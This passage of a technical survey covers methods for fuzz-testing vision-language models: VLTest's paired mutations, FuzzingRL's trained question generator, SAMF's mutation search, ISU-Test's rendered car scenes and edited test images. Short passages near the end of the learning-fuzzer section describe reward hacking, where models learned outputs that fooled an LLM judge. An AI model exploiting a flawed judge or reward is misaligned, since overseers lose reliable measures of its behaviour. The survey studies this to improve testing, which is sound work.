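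Changing only the image was the safest option, with the judge confirming 86.3% to 91.6% of candidates, compared with 77.0% to 86.8% when only the text changed and 75.0% to 83.0% when both changed. Text changes caused the most problems in statements about two pictures, which often depend on a number or a word such as "all".

As in the dog example, two changes that were harmless separately combined to alter the answer in 9,183 of the 110,152 joint candidates (8.3%). A tester who checks the new picture against the old text and the new text against the old picture would approve both changes, so the judge also has to examine the new picture and new text together.

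Of the joint candidates, 77.5% became attributed joint failures. The check on the combined input rejected 19.7%, and the checks on the single changes rejected another 2.8%. The 2.8% is low partly because VLTest had already chosen pairs for which the model gave a reference answer when either change was made alone. The single-change cells are useful mainly for showing that the failure needs both changes.

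Nine graduate students checked samples of the verdicts. Two labelled each input independently, and a third settled disagreements. Like the judge, they decided on the correct answer before seeing the model's output. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures VLTest reported, depending on the task and type of failure. If these rates hold across the totals for each task, about 9,600 of the 121,235 confirmed failures are mistakes. The true number could be much higher or lower because the samples were small. For example, agreement on joint failures on statements was 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75.2% to 97.1%.

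The judge missed some changes to the correct answer and marked some correct answers as wrong when their wording was unfamiliar. In 3,101 joint candidates, it also contradicted itself on one of the single changes. It decided that the reference answers were still correct, then marked the model's output as wrong even though the output was one of those answers. VLTest rejected these candidates, which lowered the number of reported failures.

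### Guided search found fewer failures

VLTest works through its list of image and text mutations in a fixed order, without using the model's scores. Duan and colleagues compared it with two methods that do use them. SINVAD, which they adapted to VQGAN, evolves pictures that lower the model's score for the original answer. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, beginning with the words that affect that score most. Each method could make 1,000 calls to the model per seed. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per 1,000 calls.

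| Input changed | Guided by scores | VLTest, without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 28.6 (SINVAD) | 56.1 |
| Text | 21.5 (TextFooler) | 51.9 |

Across the six combinations, VLTest found 1.8 to 2.1 times as many failures as SINVAD and 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as TextFooler. The guided methods sometimes ran out of options before using all their calls, but comparing failures per call actually made narrows the gap only slightly.

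One possible reason is that guided search keeps returning to the same area. When Duan and colleagues combined SINVAD's pictures with TextFooler's sentences, the resulting joint failures involved about 32 different pictures and 30 different texts per seed, compared with about 106 and 102 for VLTest. Guidance may also reward the wrong thing, since one way to lower a model's score for "brown" is to make the donuts yellow. The filters block some of these pictures before a call is made, but the search has already used calls on any that only the judge rejects.

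The methods differ in the edits they make as well as in whether they use scores, so the experiment doesn't show that ignoring scores is better in general. SINVAD adjusts the continuous values that VQGAN calculates before choosing its codes, while VLTest swaps the codes themselves and tries very distant replacements. When the researchers limited VLTest to the nearest 2,047 replacements, it found 17% fewer joint failures, so the range of its edits accounts for some of its success. A direct test of guidance would use the same edits with and without scores.

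VLTest uses one kind of feedback. After testing each change alone, its stable-first strategy tests pairs of changes, starting with those where the model gave a reference answer to each change alone. The table compares this strategy with simpler ways of choosing pairs.

| How VLTest pairs the changes | Attributed joint failures per 1,000 joint calls |
|---|---|
| At random, without filters | 69.9 |
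| At random, with filters | 118.9 |
| In rotation, with filters | 121.9 |
| Stable-first, with filters | 142.3 |

Stable-first had a 17% higher yield of attributed joint failures than rotation. A joint failure counts as attributed only if the model answers correctly after each single change. Rotation used 14.8% of its calls on pairs that had already failed this requirement and could almost never count. Moving those calls to useful pairs should raise the yield by a factor of 1 / 0.852, or about 17%, which matches the observed gain. Feedback therefore saved calls but did not lead VLTest to pairs that were more likely to fail.

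Coverage feedback helped far more in the toy image parser, because an input that passed the outer check brought the search closer to the crash behind the inner check. A picture that the model answers correctly isn't known to bring the search closer to a failure. For VLTest, filtering out bad mutations helped much more than choosing among the good ones, since the filters raised the yield of random pairing by 70%.

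The researchers also ran the parts of MetaRA that fit their setup on the two models that answer questions. VLTest found 2.8 times as many joint failures with the same budget, but MetaRA ran out of combinations about halfway through. The difference per call was smaller, with about 185 failures per 1,000 calls for VLTest and 128 for MetaRA.

### Results on larger models

VLTest also found joint failures in four general-purpose VLMs. The figures are again per 1,000 joint calls.

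| Model | Captions | Statements | Questions | Seeds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 169.0 | 148.2 | 249.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 135.6 | 111.8 | 176.4 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 139.5 | 121.6 | 172.9 | 38 to 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127.3 | 125.0 | 193.6 | 40 to 44 |

The larger Qwen model had 20% to 29% fewer joint failures than the smaller one. The comparison is rough because each model was tested on seeds it had answered correctly, and the two sets differ.

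Duan and colleagues have less evidence on the two commercial models. They gave each seed only 50 joint calls, compared with 1,000 for the Qwen models. For GPT-4o mini on captions, stable-first beat random ordering of the same stable pairs by 5.6 failures per 1,000, a difference of about 12 failures. Both models are also old. The GPT-4o mini version dates from July 2024, and Google and OpenAI have since released several stronger generations, so these rates are weak evidence about their current models.

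Commercial models can give different answers to the same request, which could be mistaken for a failure. VLTest therefore ran the seed and every cell of each candidate five times and required at least three answers to support the verdict. Between 2.3% and 4.7% of the seeds produced varying outputs.

The fixed picture size is a larger limitation for testing the image pathway. Under Qwen3-VL's formula, a 256-by-256-pixel image becomes just 64 visual tokens. Small print on a scanned form would be illegible at that size. Because the size never changes, VLTest also can't cross the thresholds where Lin and colleagues found extra errors. Its four cells would work equally well with other image changes, such as a one-pixel resize paired with a paraphrase.

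### How far to trust a model as judge

Other studies of VLM judges give reasons for caution. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador, in good answers to questions about images. They had people check that each error deserved a lower score, then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges.

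Without a reference, the judges gave the flawed answer the same score as the good one in 24.6% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the judge and the instructions. With the good answer as a reference, they still gave a perfect score to between 15.1% (Gemini) and 21.8% (Qwen) of the flawed answers. These results support showing the judge the seed's answer, as VLTest does, but also suggest that a reference doesn't solve the problem. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

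These rates don't carry over directly to VLTest. Khan and colleagues often tested long answers with one subtle error, while VLTest's judge mostly assesses single-word or yes-or-no answers. The harder part of the judge's task is identifying what changed in the picture.

A VLM used to judge whether a changed answer is a failure may make little use of the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked VLMs to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, then repeated the test without the image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human choices 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it. The judges tended to pick the more informative answer even when it was wrong, and often did so on questions they had answered correctly when asked directly.

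VLTest's short answers leave less room for this bias, and its judge decides what the correct answer should be before it sees the output. Zou and colleagues used a similar separation. Their judge corrects the candidate answers against the image before comparing them, which improved performance by up to 9.8%. But a judge that makes little use of the image could still decide too readily that an edit preserved the answer. Every such mistake turns a correct response into a reported failure, and missed changes were among the errors that VLTest's annotators found.

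All of VLTest's counts depend on Llama-4-Maverick as the judge. The researchers chose it because none of the models under test belongs to the same family, which makes shared mistakes less likely. Two unrelated models can still both misread a small digit, in which case the judge would accept the wrong output and the failure would not be counted. The annotators agreed with 85% to 95% of a sample of VLTest's rejected joint candidates, but nobody measured how many failures the judge missed for the competing methods. If it missed more of SINVAD's failures than VLTest's, the gap between them would be partly an artefact of the judge.

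As a simple check, testers could add a second judge from another model family, accept the cases where the two agree and send the rest to people. Agreement wouldn't expose mistakes that both judges make, and the second judge would need more computing. Two checks on each of VLTest's 148,314 candidates already come to nearly 300,000 calls to the judge, none of which count towards the budget of 1,000. Miller's fuzzer got its verdicts from the operating system with almost no extra computing, but checking a VLM's answer can take as much computing as producing it. A judge's errors matter even more when developers use it to reward a model during training, because the model can learn to exploit them.

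## Fuzzers that learn from the model's mistakes

A fuzzer can use a judge's verdicts to favour the kinds of input that have already made the model fail, instead of keeping inputs that raise coverage. Two systems from 2026 do this. FuzzingRL trains a second VLM to write harder questions about photographs. SAMF (Self-Adaptive Multimodal Fuzzing) searches for the combinations of image and text mutations that cause the most errors.

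A fuzzer for ordinary software would learn little from failures because crashes are so rare. In the toy image parser, a blind mutation had a 1 in 328 million chance of causing the crash, so a fuzzer that learned only from crashes would learn nothing until it had found the bug. VLMs fail far more often. FuzzingRL's target model got 13.42% of questions wrong before the first round of failure-based training. At that rate, there is a 68% chance of at least one failure in eight independent questions.

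### How FuzzingRL trains its question generator

Xu and colleagues list 24 abilities to test, such as recognising objects, naming colours, counting, reading text and judging people's intentions. They pair each ability with each of eight mutation roles, which gives 192 combinations.

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Visual perturbation | Flips the picture or adds mild noise, but keeps the question |
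| Linguistic paraphrasing | Rewords the question |
| Discourse logic | Adds a negation or a similar construction |
| Contextual bias | Adds a plausible suggestion that the picture doesn't support |
| Compositional reasoning | Combines conditions, such as colour, position and size |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Asks about something visible but unexpected, such as a sixth finger |
| Spatial reasoning | Asks about depth, overlap or perspective |
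| Hypothetical reasoning | Asks what would change if objects were added, removed or recoloured |

Only the first role changes the picture, and only slightly, so FuzzingRL mostly mutates questions.

Xu and colleagues first train the question generator, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples of all 192 combinations. In each later round, the generator writes several questions about the same image and ability, using different roles and wording. The target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answers them, and a judge scores each result as 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is correct and −1 if the question can't be answered from the picture.

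Here is an invented example for a photograph of three parked cars, with counting as the ability:

| Role | Question | Target's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | What is the number of cars? | 3 | 0 |
| Compositional | How many red cars are left of the tree? | 1 | 0 |
| Hypothetical | If 20 more cars like the one on the left arrived, how many would there be? | 22 | 1 |
| Contextual bias | How many of the cars belong to local residents? | 2 | −1 |

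The highest-scoring question, about 20 more cars, becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring, about local residents, the rejected one. Both questions use the same picture and test the same ability, so the generator learns which roles and wording cause errors rather than which photographs are difficult.

Xu and colleagues train the generator on these pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation. It raises the probability of the preferred question relative to the rejected one by reducing

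loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

Δ is how much the gap between the two questions' log-probabilities has grown since the rounds began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap counts. Another term discourages the generator from moving too far from its starting point.

At first Δ is 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose an update makes the question about 20 more cars 1.5 times as likely and the question about residents half as likely. The ratio between their probabilities triples, so Δ is log 3. With β = 1, σ rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. The update also affects what the generator writes about other photographs, and more of its questions may now involve imaginary additions.

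Without the score of −1, the generator could earn rewards by producing unanswerable questions. The three-way score also provides useful pairs when the target makes no mistakes, since the generator can still learn to produce answerable questions rather than unanswerable ones.

GPT-4o judges each answer five times. The system accepts the majority verdict if at least four runs agree, each with a confidence of 0.90 or more. Otherwise, a person decides. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 88.12% of the time on the confident cases and 61.14% on the rest, so its confidence helps identify which cases need a person.

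Even an error rate of about 12% can badly distort the rewards while real failures are rare. Suppose the judge is equally likely to mislabel right and wrong answers, and the target answers 13.42% of questions wrongly. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would correctly mark 118 as wrong but also mark 103 correct answers as wrong, so nearly half the rewards would be undeserved. With 34.47% of answers wrong, the undeserved share would fall to about a fifth. The real judge's errors may follow a different pattern, but the calculation shows that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the rewards.

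### Results on the target and on other models

Over four rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%, making its error rate about 2.6 times as high. Human annotators marked the answers in the evaluation, so GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge did not directly inflate the final error rate.

Xu and colleagues also compared the trained generator with other models. The error rates cover only answerable questions.

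| Question generator | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 0.00% | 100.00% | – |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 1.00% | 12.84% | 93.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.71% | 9.33% | 95.83% |
| GPT-4o | 7.59% | 4.50% | 91.37% |
| GPT-4o with roles | 9.62% | 4.75% | 93.08% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with roles | 14.67% | 2.33% | 98.75% |
| FuzzingRL without role prompts | 31.26% | 7.67% | 91.13% |
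| FuzzingRL | 34.47% | 7.75% | 91.50% |

The paper compares the small generator's score of 34.47% after training with its 0% before training. The untrained version scored 0% because it wrote no answerable questions, so this comparison doesn't measure how hard the questions were. Qwen2.5-VL-72B with role prompts is a better baseline. The trained 7B generator caused more than twice as many errors as that model, and it kept most of that advantage without the role prompts.

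It is also unclear which model answered the questions. The paper names GPT-4o, but the error rate of 34.47% matches the final accuracy reported for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. GPT-4o got only 16.14% wrong in a separate test on the trained generator's questions, so the table probably describes Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

That separate test measured how well the questions transfer to other models, all now old. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy at 83.86%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (78.71%), Qwen3-VL-32B (73.78%), Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (69.58%) and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (67.45%). People answered every question correctly. The original target scored 65.53%, lower than even the much smaller Llama and LLaVA models, which suggests that the generator learned some weaknesses specific to its target.

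The training curves support this. The target's error rate kept rising with more training, but those of three other models peaked around the fourth round and sometimes fell afterwards, so Xu and colleagues stopped at four rounds. A developer testing only one model might continue, but a team building a test for many models should check transfer after each round.

The recurring failures included miscounting groups of more than five objects, answering "yes" too readily, and giving different answers to questions worded with "closer to you" and "closer to the camera". These findings about VLMs are useful but provide little evidence about preprocessing. For example, a model can count the visible cars correctly and still get the question about 20 extra cars wrong because it adds incorrectly.

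### How SAMF searches for mutations

SAMF changes images much more heavily. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents it together with UniHall, a benchmark of 2,170 image–question pairs. UniHall tests for hallucinations, meaning answers that the picture, the instructions or known facts don't support. It divides hallucinations into errors about objects, instructions and knowledge, with three subtypes of each.

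The image mutations come in five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Change to the image input |
|---|---|
| Easy | Extend the background and add stickers, logos or text there |
| Common | Add copies that are rotated, cropped, blurred or otherwise altered |
| Medium | Lower the image quality before making the copies |
| Hard | Add copies in different visual styles |
| Extreme | Combine several different pictures, only one of which matters |

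When there are several images, the prompt tells the model which one to use. Text mutations add irrelevant sentences, repeated constraints, complicated grammar, misleading ideas that the prompt then denies, or references to supposed experts.

A policy is a choice of up to five text mutations and five image mutations, each with a strength from 1 to 5. SAMF uses 20% of the examples to search for one policy for each combination of hallucination subtype and question format (yes-or-no or open-ended). It then applies that policy to every example with that combination.

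The heuristic search is a form of hill climbing. It starts with a random policy, makes a small change and tests the result on four examples. If the error score is at least as high as before, it keeps the change and tests the policy on all the examples set aside for the search. It repeats this for 16 steps.

The learned search treats each policy as a slot machine with an unknown payout, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. It creates 1,024 policies and tries each on four examples. For 16 more steps, it can choose the policy with the highest value of

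average error score + c × √(ln(t + 1) / n)

where t is the step, n is the number of times the search has tried that policy, and c controls how much it favours less-tested policies. It then tests the best three on all the search examples and keeps the winner.

This method is mostly random sampling, although Zhou and colleagues call it reinforcement learning. The first pass uses 4,096 model evaluations, while the 16 adaptive steps use only 64. Four examples per policy are too few to rank the policies reliably. If every policy caused errors half the time, about 64 of the 1,024 would get four errors out of four by chance.

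Training took 37 minutes for the learned search and about ten and a half hours for the heuristic search, which the paper describes as a 16.8-fold speed-up. But the learned search ran on eight graphics processors and the heuristic search on one, so the gap in total processor time is only about 2.1-fold. By the paper's formulas, a group with 40 search examples needs 4,280 evaluations for the learned search and at most 748 for hill climbing, so the speed-up doesn't come from needing fewer evaluations.

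SAMF's main measure counts an answer as a hallucination if text matching or a GPT judge finds that it resembles a listed wrong answer. Other measures check each claim in an answer separately, using tools such as object detectors, or use a GPT judge's rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10. Unlike the judge that Duan and colleagues used, none of these first checks that the mutation preserved the correct answer.

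The main measure agreed with people on 74.1% of answers. It caught 90.5% of the hallucinations that people identified, but the published scores imply that people considered only about 55% of the answers it flagged to be hallucinations. The 0-to-10 rating was closer to human judgement, with 80.2% agreement. Zhou and colleagues don't report agreement separately for mutated inputs, where the judges' task is harder.

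### Error rates under four kinds of testing

The tests compare the original inputs (standard), inputs mutated without an adaptive search (dynamic), and the two adaptive searches. The figures are hallucination rates on the main measure.

| Model | Standard | Dynamic | Heuristic | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.76% | 36.54% | 39.34% | 42.65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.70% | 39.82% | 49.24% | 49.93% |
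| GPT-5.2 | 27.68% | 34.29% | 36.38% | 38.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.97% | – | 48.87% | 51.27% |

The paper gives a dynamic result for Gemini 3 Flash, but all 15 numbers in that row match those for Qwen3-VL-8B under learned testing. The paper's discussion attributes one of these numbers to Qwen3-VL-8B, so the Gemini row is probably a copying error.

For the other three models, mutation without a search accounts for 41% to 60% of the rise from standard to learned testing. The learned search beat hill climbing by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Its advantage on Qwen3-VL-8B is about 15 answers out of 2,170, which could easily be chance. The published rates also appear to include the examples used to choose the policies, which would slightly favour both searches.

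The overall rates hide large changes in opposite directions. For GPT-5.2, the errors break down as follows:

| Type of error | Standard | Dynamic | Heuristic | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 22.57% | 30.26% | 44.35% | 58.84% |
| Instructions | 45.61% | 56.23% | 22.40% | 24.91% |
| Knowledge | 19.17% | 27.38% | 26.50% | 18.33% |

Under learned testing, object errors more than doubled, but instruction errors fell by almost half. The largest improvement was on questions the model should have declined to answer, where the error rate fell from 85.5% to 22.5%, possibly because some mutations add constraints such as "answer only based on visible content", which may reduce guessing. The search was supposed to raise errors in every group and could choose to make no mutations, so such a large drop suggests that the search or its scoring worked badly.

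Part of the rise in object errors may also come from image changes that altered the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues put the rise down to distorted attributes, and UniHall includes questions about attributes such as colour and size. If a style change turns a blue car green and the prompt directs the model to the altered copy, "green" is a fair answer.

### When the prompt grows with the picture

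SAMF's mutations lengthen the average prompt from 122 to 2,042, and the longest from 1,455 to 29,086. The paper doesn't state the unit for these figures, but SAMF sets its length limit in characters. A short question becomes roughly a page of text, and the model may fail because it doesn't pick out the question or because it treats a misleading sentence as true.

Such failures matter to users, but they aren't good evidence of weak image handling. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported that a picture contained no car, then answered incorrectly after the visual style was changed and a misleading idea was added to the prompt. Either change could be responsible. VLTest's four-cell design would help separate their effects.

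Prompt length may also affect the judge. Zhou and colleagues observe that longer prompts often lead to longer answers, and that their main measure can flag a whole answer because of one unsupported fragment. A search that uses this measure as its reward could therefore favour mutations that make the model wordier, even if its central answer stays correct.

The image mutations need separate controls too. Extending the background changes the picture's dimensions, which can change the resizing, tiling or token grid. To measure the effect of stickers alone, a tester should compare the result with that from an equally large plain background. Extra copies of an image add data as well as distraction. Five copies of the phone photograph at its original size would give Qwen3-VL 3,565 visual tokens instead of 713.

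### Narrowing onto a few weaknesses

Reward-guided search can find failures more efficiently. FuzzingRL's small trained generator outperformed a model ten times its size, and it can reuse what it learns on new photographs. That reuse may explain why feedback helped FuzzingRL but not SINVAD, which found fewer failures than VLTest's fixed order. SINVAD starts a new search from each seed, whereas FuzzingRL's training changes how the generator treats every image. A full comparison would have to count the questions and judgements used in training.

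A fuzzer rewarded for each failure may keep exploiting the first reliable weakness it finds, because the reward gives no incentive to find a second. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that, in tests of text models, trained generators tended to settle on the single pattern that succeeded most often. Training several generators on different examples restored some variety.

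Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, measured the same effect with VLMs. Their system resembles FuzzingRL but leaves the images unchanged. Its reward can include two bonuses for variety, one for questions that differ in meaning from earlier successes on the same image and one for questions that open with different words. The second bonus is

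1 / (1 + number of earlier successes with the same opening)

so a new opening such as "How many" earns 1 the first time but only 0.01 after 99 successes. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both question generator and target.

| Reward | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 32.20% | 0.30 | 109 |
| Failure, with a penalty for invalid questions | 66.70% | 0.16 | 108 |
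| Added bonus for new meanings | 56.54% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Both bonuses | 47.58% | 0.53 | 126 |

Without a reward for variety, the generator kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many...". This version produced the highest failure rate, so a tester who compared systems only on failure rate would choose the most repetitive one. With both variety bonuses, the failure rate was still well above the 39.89% achieved by the best method that didn't use reinforcement learning.

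The bonus and the measure both depend on how a question starts, which partly explains the improvement in openings. The number of skills is better evidence, and it suggests less narrowing. The repetitive generator tested 108 skills, almost the same number as the untrained one. It seems to have applied a few templates to many kinds of content rather than abandoning most of the content.

Generators can also exploit a bonus for variety. When Jain and colleagues defined an opening as one word instead of two, the variety score stayed at 0.16 because the generator changed the first word and little else.

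FuzzingRL's evidence of variety is weaker. Its distinct-question ratio is the share of questions about one image that remain after removing duplicates. If an image has 24 questions, one for each ability, a ratio of 91.5% means about 22 are different. Questions about different abilities would usually differ anyway, and a fuzzer that asked the same 24 different questions about every image would score 100%. The ratio therefore can't detect the narrowing that Jain and colleagues found. SAMF gives no measure of how varied its failures are, and it applies a single policy to each group.

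A search can also end up exploiting errors in its judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a text model in training learned to output empty openings such as "Solution" because the judge accepted them as correct answers. A question generator could similarly learn to produce questions for which the judge wrongly marks good answers as failures. To detect this, testers can have people check a sample from each round and track whether the gap between the reward and the human verdicts grows. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related measure, the rate at which training newly rewards invalid behaviour.

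Jain and colleagues reduced the risk by using Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking as the judge during training and Gemini 3 Flash for the evaluation. Gemini's judgments matched people's 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong. FuzzingRL's human evaluation is a stronger safeguard for its final error rate. SAMF's search and final tests both rely on automatic measures, so its reported gains are the most exposed to this risk.

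Testers could adapt the variety bonus to image mutations. A fuzzer rewarded only for changed answers might keep testing heights of 1,007 and 1,008 pixels after finding that this threshold often causes errors. A reward that shrinks with each success at the same threshold would push it towards other sizes. *DreamTest* (2026), a study of testing for trained control agents, separately evaluates how well a method finds failures and how diverse those failures are, with a fixed number of simulator runs for each. The same approach would show whether a learning fuzzer finds more kinds of failure or only triggers the same kind more often.

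## Test images made by rendering and by image editing

FuzzingRL and SAMF both learned from judges that made many mistakes. A fuzzer that builds its own scenes can avoid this problem. If a program puts a suitcase on the back seat of a virtual car and then renders the image, the answer to "Where is the suitcase?" is already in the scene data.

ISU-Test, a tool developed with the carmaker BMW and published in 2026, tests VLMs this way on pictures of car interiors. ISU stands for in-car scene understanding, which a car could use to notice that a driver is distracted. Photographing enough real drivers, child seats and luggage is expensive, and often impossible early in a car's design.

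### Pictures with known answers

A renderer is a program that calculates what a camera would see in a three-dimensional scene. ISU-Test describes each scene with 19 parameters:

| Part of the scene | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Driver | Gender, expression, weight, height, shirt colour, seat belt, position of phone |
| Child | Whether there is a seat, which way it faces, whether a child is in it |
| Luggage | Whether there is a suitcase, its place, angle and colour |
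| Small objects | Phone, cola bottle, cola can |
| Light | Car lights on or off, outside light high, medium or low |

These parameters allow about 8.7 million combinations, not counting the suitcase's angle. Some produce the same picture, since the suitcase's colour makes no difference when there is no suitcase. For each combination, ISU-Test chooses and places the 3D models and sets the lights. The renderer then calculates each pixel's colour as seen from the in-car camera, imitating that camera's automatic exposure. The correct labels come from the same parameters.

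A label can be correct for a scene even when the picture doesn't clearly show what the label describes. In ISU-Test, for example, the front seats partly hide luggage in the back, and a black belt is hard to see against a black shirt. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) checks for this problem in rendered scenes of solar installation and car repair. Its program traces lines from the camera to points on an object to see whether anything blocks the view, and it requires the digits on a gauge to be at least 14 pixels tall. Across 26 VLMs, the average score was 0.71 on randomly framed pictures that passed such checks and 0.50 on those that didn't. Without the checks, a tester would blame the model for wrong answers to some questions that nobody could answer from the picture.

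### Searching for difficult scenes

In the question-answering study, the system under test has to report 12 facts about each scene. ISU-Test scores the reply with a fitness function, the number that guides the search:

fitness = Σ weight of each correct label

Eight labels, including the seat belt and the direction of the child seat, are weighted 0.10 each. The other four (gender, expression, bottle and can) are weighted 0.05 each, so a perfect reply scores 1, and any lower score counts as a failure. The search is designed to lower this score while raising a second one, which measures how different the scenes are from each other.

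A search with two such goals usually works by evolution. It starts with a group of random scenes, makes new ones by changing or combining their parameters, and keeps those that do well on either goal. Here is an invented example that follows one scene and looks only at the first goal:

| Change to the scene | Wrong labels | Fitness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | Starting scene |
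| Turn the child seat to face forwards | Seat direction | 0.90 | Keep |
| Change the shirt from white to black | Seat direction, belt | 0.80 | Keep |
| Brighten the outside light | Seat direction | 0.90 | Discard |
| Move the suitcase to the back seat | Seat direction, belt, suitcase location | 0.70 | Keep |

The search can add difficulties one at a time, as with the toy image parser, but here the score guiding it directly measures wrong answers.

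ISU-Test compared its search with randomly chosen scenes on five systems. BMW supplied two versions of an industrial prototype, ISU and the cheaper ISU-Flash. The other three systems, all now old, were GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model MoonDream2. The table gives the share of scenes that caused failures.

| System | Any label wrong, random → search | Fitness below 0.8, random → search |
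|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7% → 88.2% | 1.8% → 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% → 60.0% | 1.5% → 15.2% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| ISU | 37.2% → 66.5% | 5.7% → 20.8% |
| ISU-Flash | 30.0% → 61.7% | 2.3% → 14.2% |

The reported gain of up to 10 times comes from Gemini at the 0.8 threshold, which requires at least three wrong labels. Under the study's own definition of failure, the search raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1, except on MoonDream2, which failed on every scene with or without the search. The advantage is largest for severe failures, as the step-by-step example suggests. But random testing found only about eight severe failures per run for Gemini, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

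Gemini and both prototypes most often made mistakes about the direction of the child seat, which matters for safety. GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake was calling a happy driver serious. This error has a weight of only 0.05, but under the strict definition it makes the whole scene a failure. That helps explain why GPT-5-Chat's failure rate is so high under that definition and much lower at 0.8.

A second study asked three of the systems to describe the scene freely. ISU-Test makes a reference caption by filling in a template with the scene's parameters, and a reply fails if its similarity to that caption scores below 0.65. The published failure rates are for thresholds on either side of this. For Gemini, the search raised the rate from 27.5% to 58.3% at a threshold of 0.7, and from 4.0% to 19.3% at 0.6. The search made almost no difference for MoonDream2.

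Free-text descriptions are hard to judge even when the tester knows what is in the scene. In the paper's example of a failed description, which scored 0.56, the developers fault the model for omitting the driver's gender and the seat belt. But the description does imply a seat belt, since it says the driver is "buckled into the driver's seat", and the prompt's reader may not have needed to know the driver's gender. The question-answering results are more reliable because they come from comparing fixed labels.

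### Failure coverage

To find out whether the search kept producing the same kind of failure, the developers pooled the failing scenes from all runs. They used CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, to place similar scenes close together, then divided the scenes into clusters. For each method,

failure coverage = clusters with at least one of its failures / all clusters

If the pooled failures form 20 clusters and a method finds failures in 15 of them, its coverage is 75%, no matter how many failures it finds in each. A separate measure, entropy, is highest when the method's failures are spread evenly across the clusters.

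| Study and system | Random | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, all five systems | 95.4% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Captions, GPT-5-Chat | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Captions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.4% |
| Captions, MoonDream2 | 73.6% | 79.3% |

The largest gain, 3.6 times, again comes from Gemini. In the question-answering study, random testing already reached nearly every cluster, so the search could add almost nothing.

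Even the gain on captions is partly due to the search finding more failures. It found roughly three to seven times as many failing captions for Gemini as random testing did, and more failures tend to fall into more clusters. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each method. The clusters also group scenes by appearance, so a model that always misjudges the child seat could have failures in many clusters for a single reason.

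### Editing photographs by instruction

A tester can also ask an image model to edit a real photograph instead of building a scene. This keeps most of the realism and takes far less preparation, but someone has to check the edited picture to be sure what it shows. VLTest has the same problem when it edits images through discrete codes.

In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked 20 PhD students to check ten kinds of edit, with 50 seed images for each. The students scored the edits from 0 to 5 on whether they made the requested change, left everything else alone and produced a valid picture. The researchers treated scores above 2 as satisfactory.

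Three of the four AI methods used a VLM (LLaVA, CogVLM or GPT-4V) to describe the desired picture, then passed the description and the photograph to an image generator. The fourth, InstP2P, used a generator retrained to follow editing instructions directly. The table shows some of the results.

| Edit | Method | Change made | Rest preserved | Valid picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put glasses on a dog | InstP2P | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
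| Change the background to a library | InstP2P | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Dress a dog in clothes | GPT-4V | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Add snow to a street | LLaVA | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Add snow to a street | InstP2P | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | GPT-4V | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | Ordinary code | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI methods added glasses well, but none could rotate a picture or reliably increase its contrast, which ordinary code does almost perfectly. LLaVA added convincing snow but altered other details of the street. When asked to close a person's eyes, the models usually replaced them with different eyes. InstP2P's near-perfect scores for preserving a street scene are misleading because it usually returned the photograph unchanged.

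Wang and colleagues then counted how often the edited pictures caused faults in three image classifiers, none of them a VLM.

| Edit | Method | Change made (0–5) | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase contrast | Ordinary code | 4.9 | 6.0% to 8.4% |
| Add snow to a general photograph | Older generator | 0.1 | 14.4% to 16.0% |
| Change the background | InstP2P | 2.6 | 11.2% to 13.2% |
| Give a dog bionic legs | CogVLM | 1.3 | 10.1% to 10.9% |
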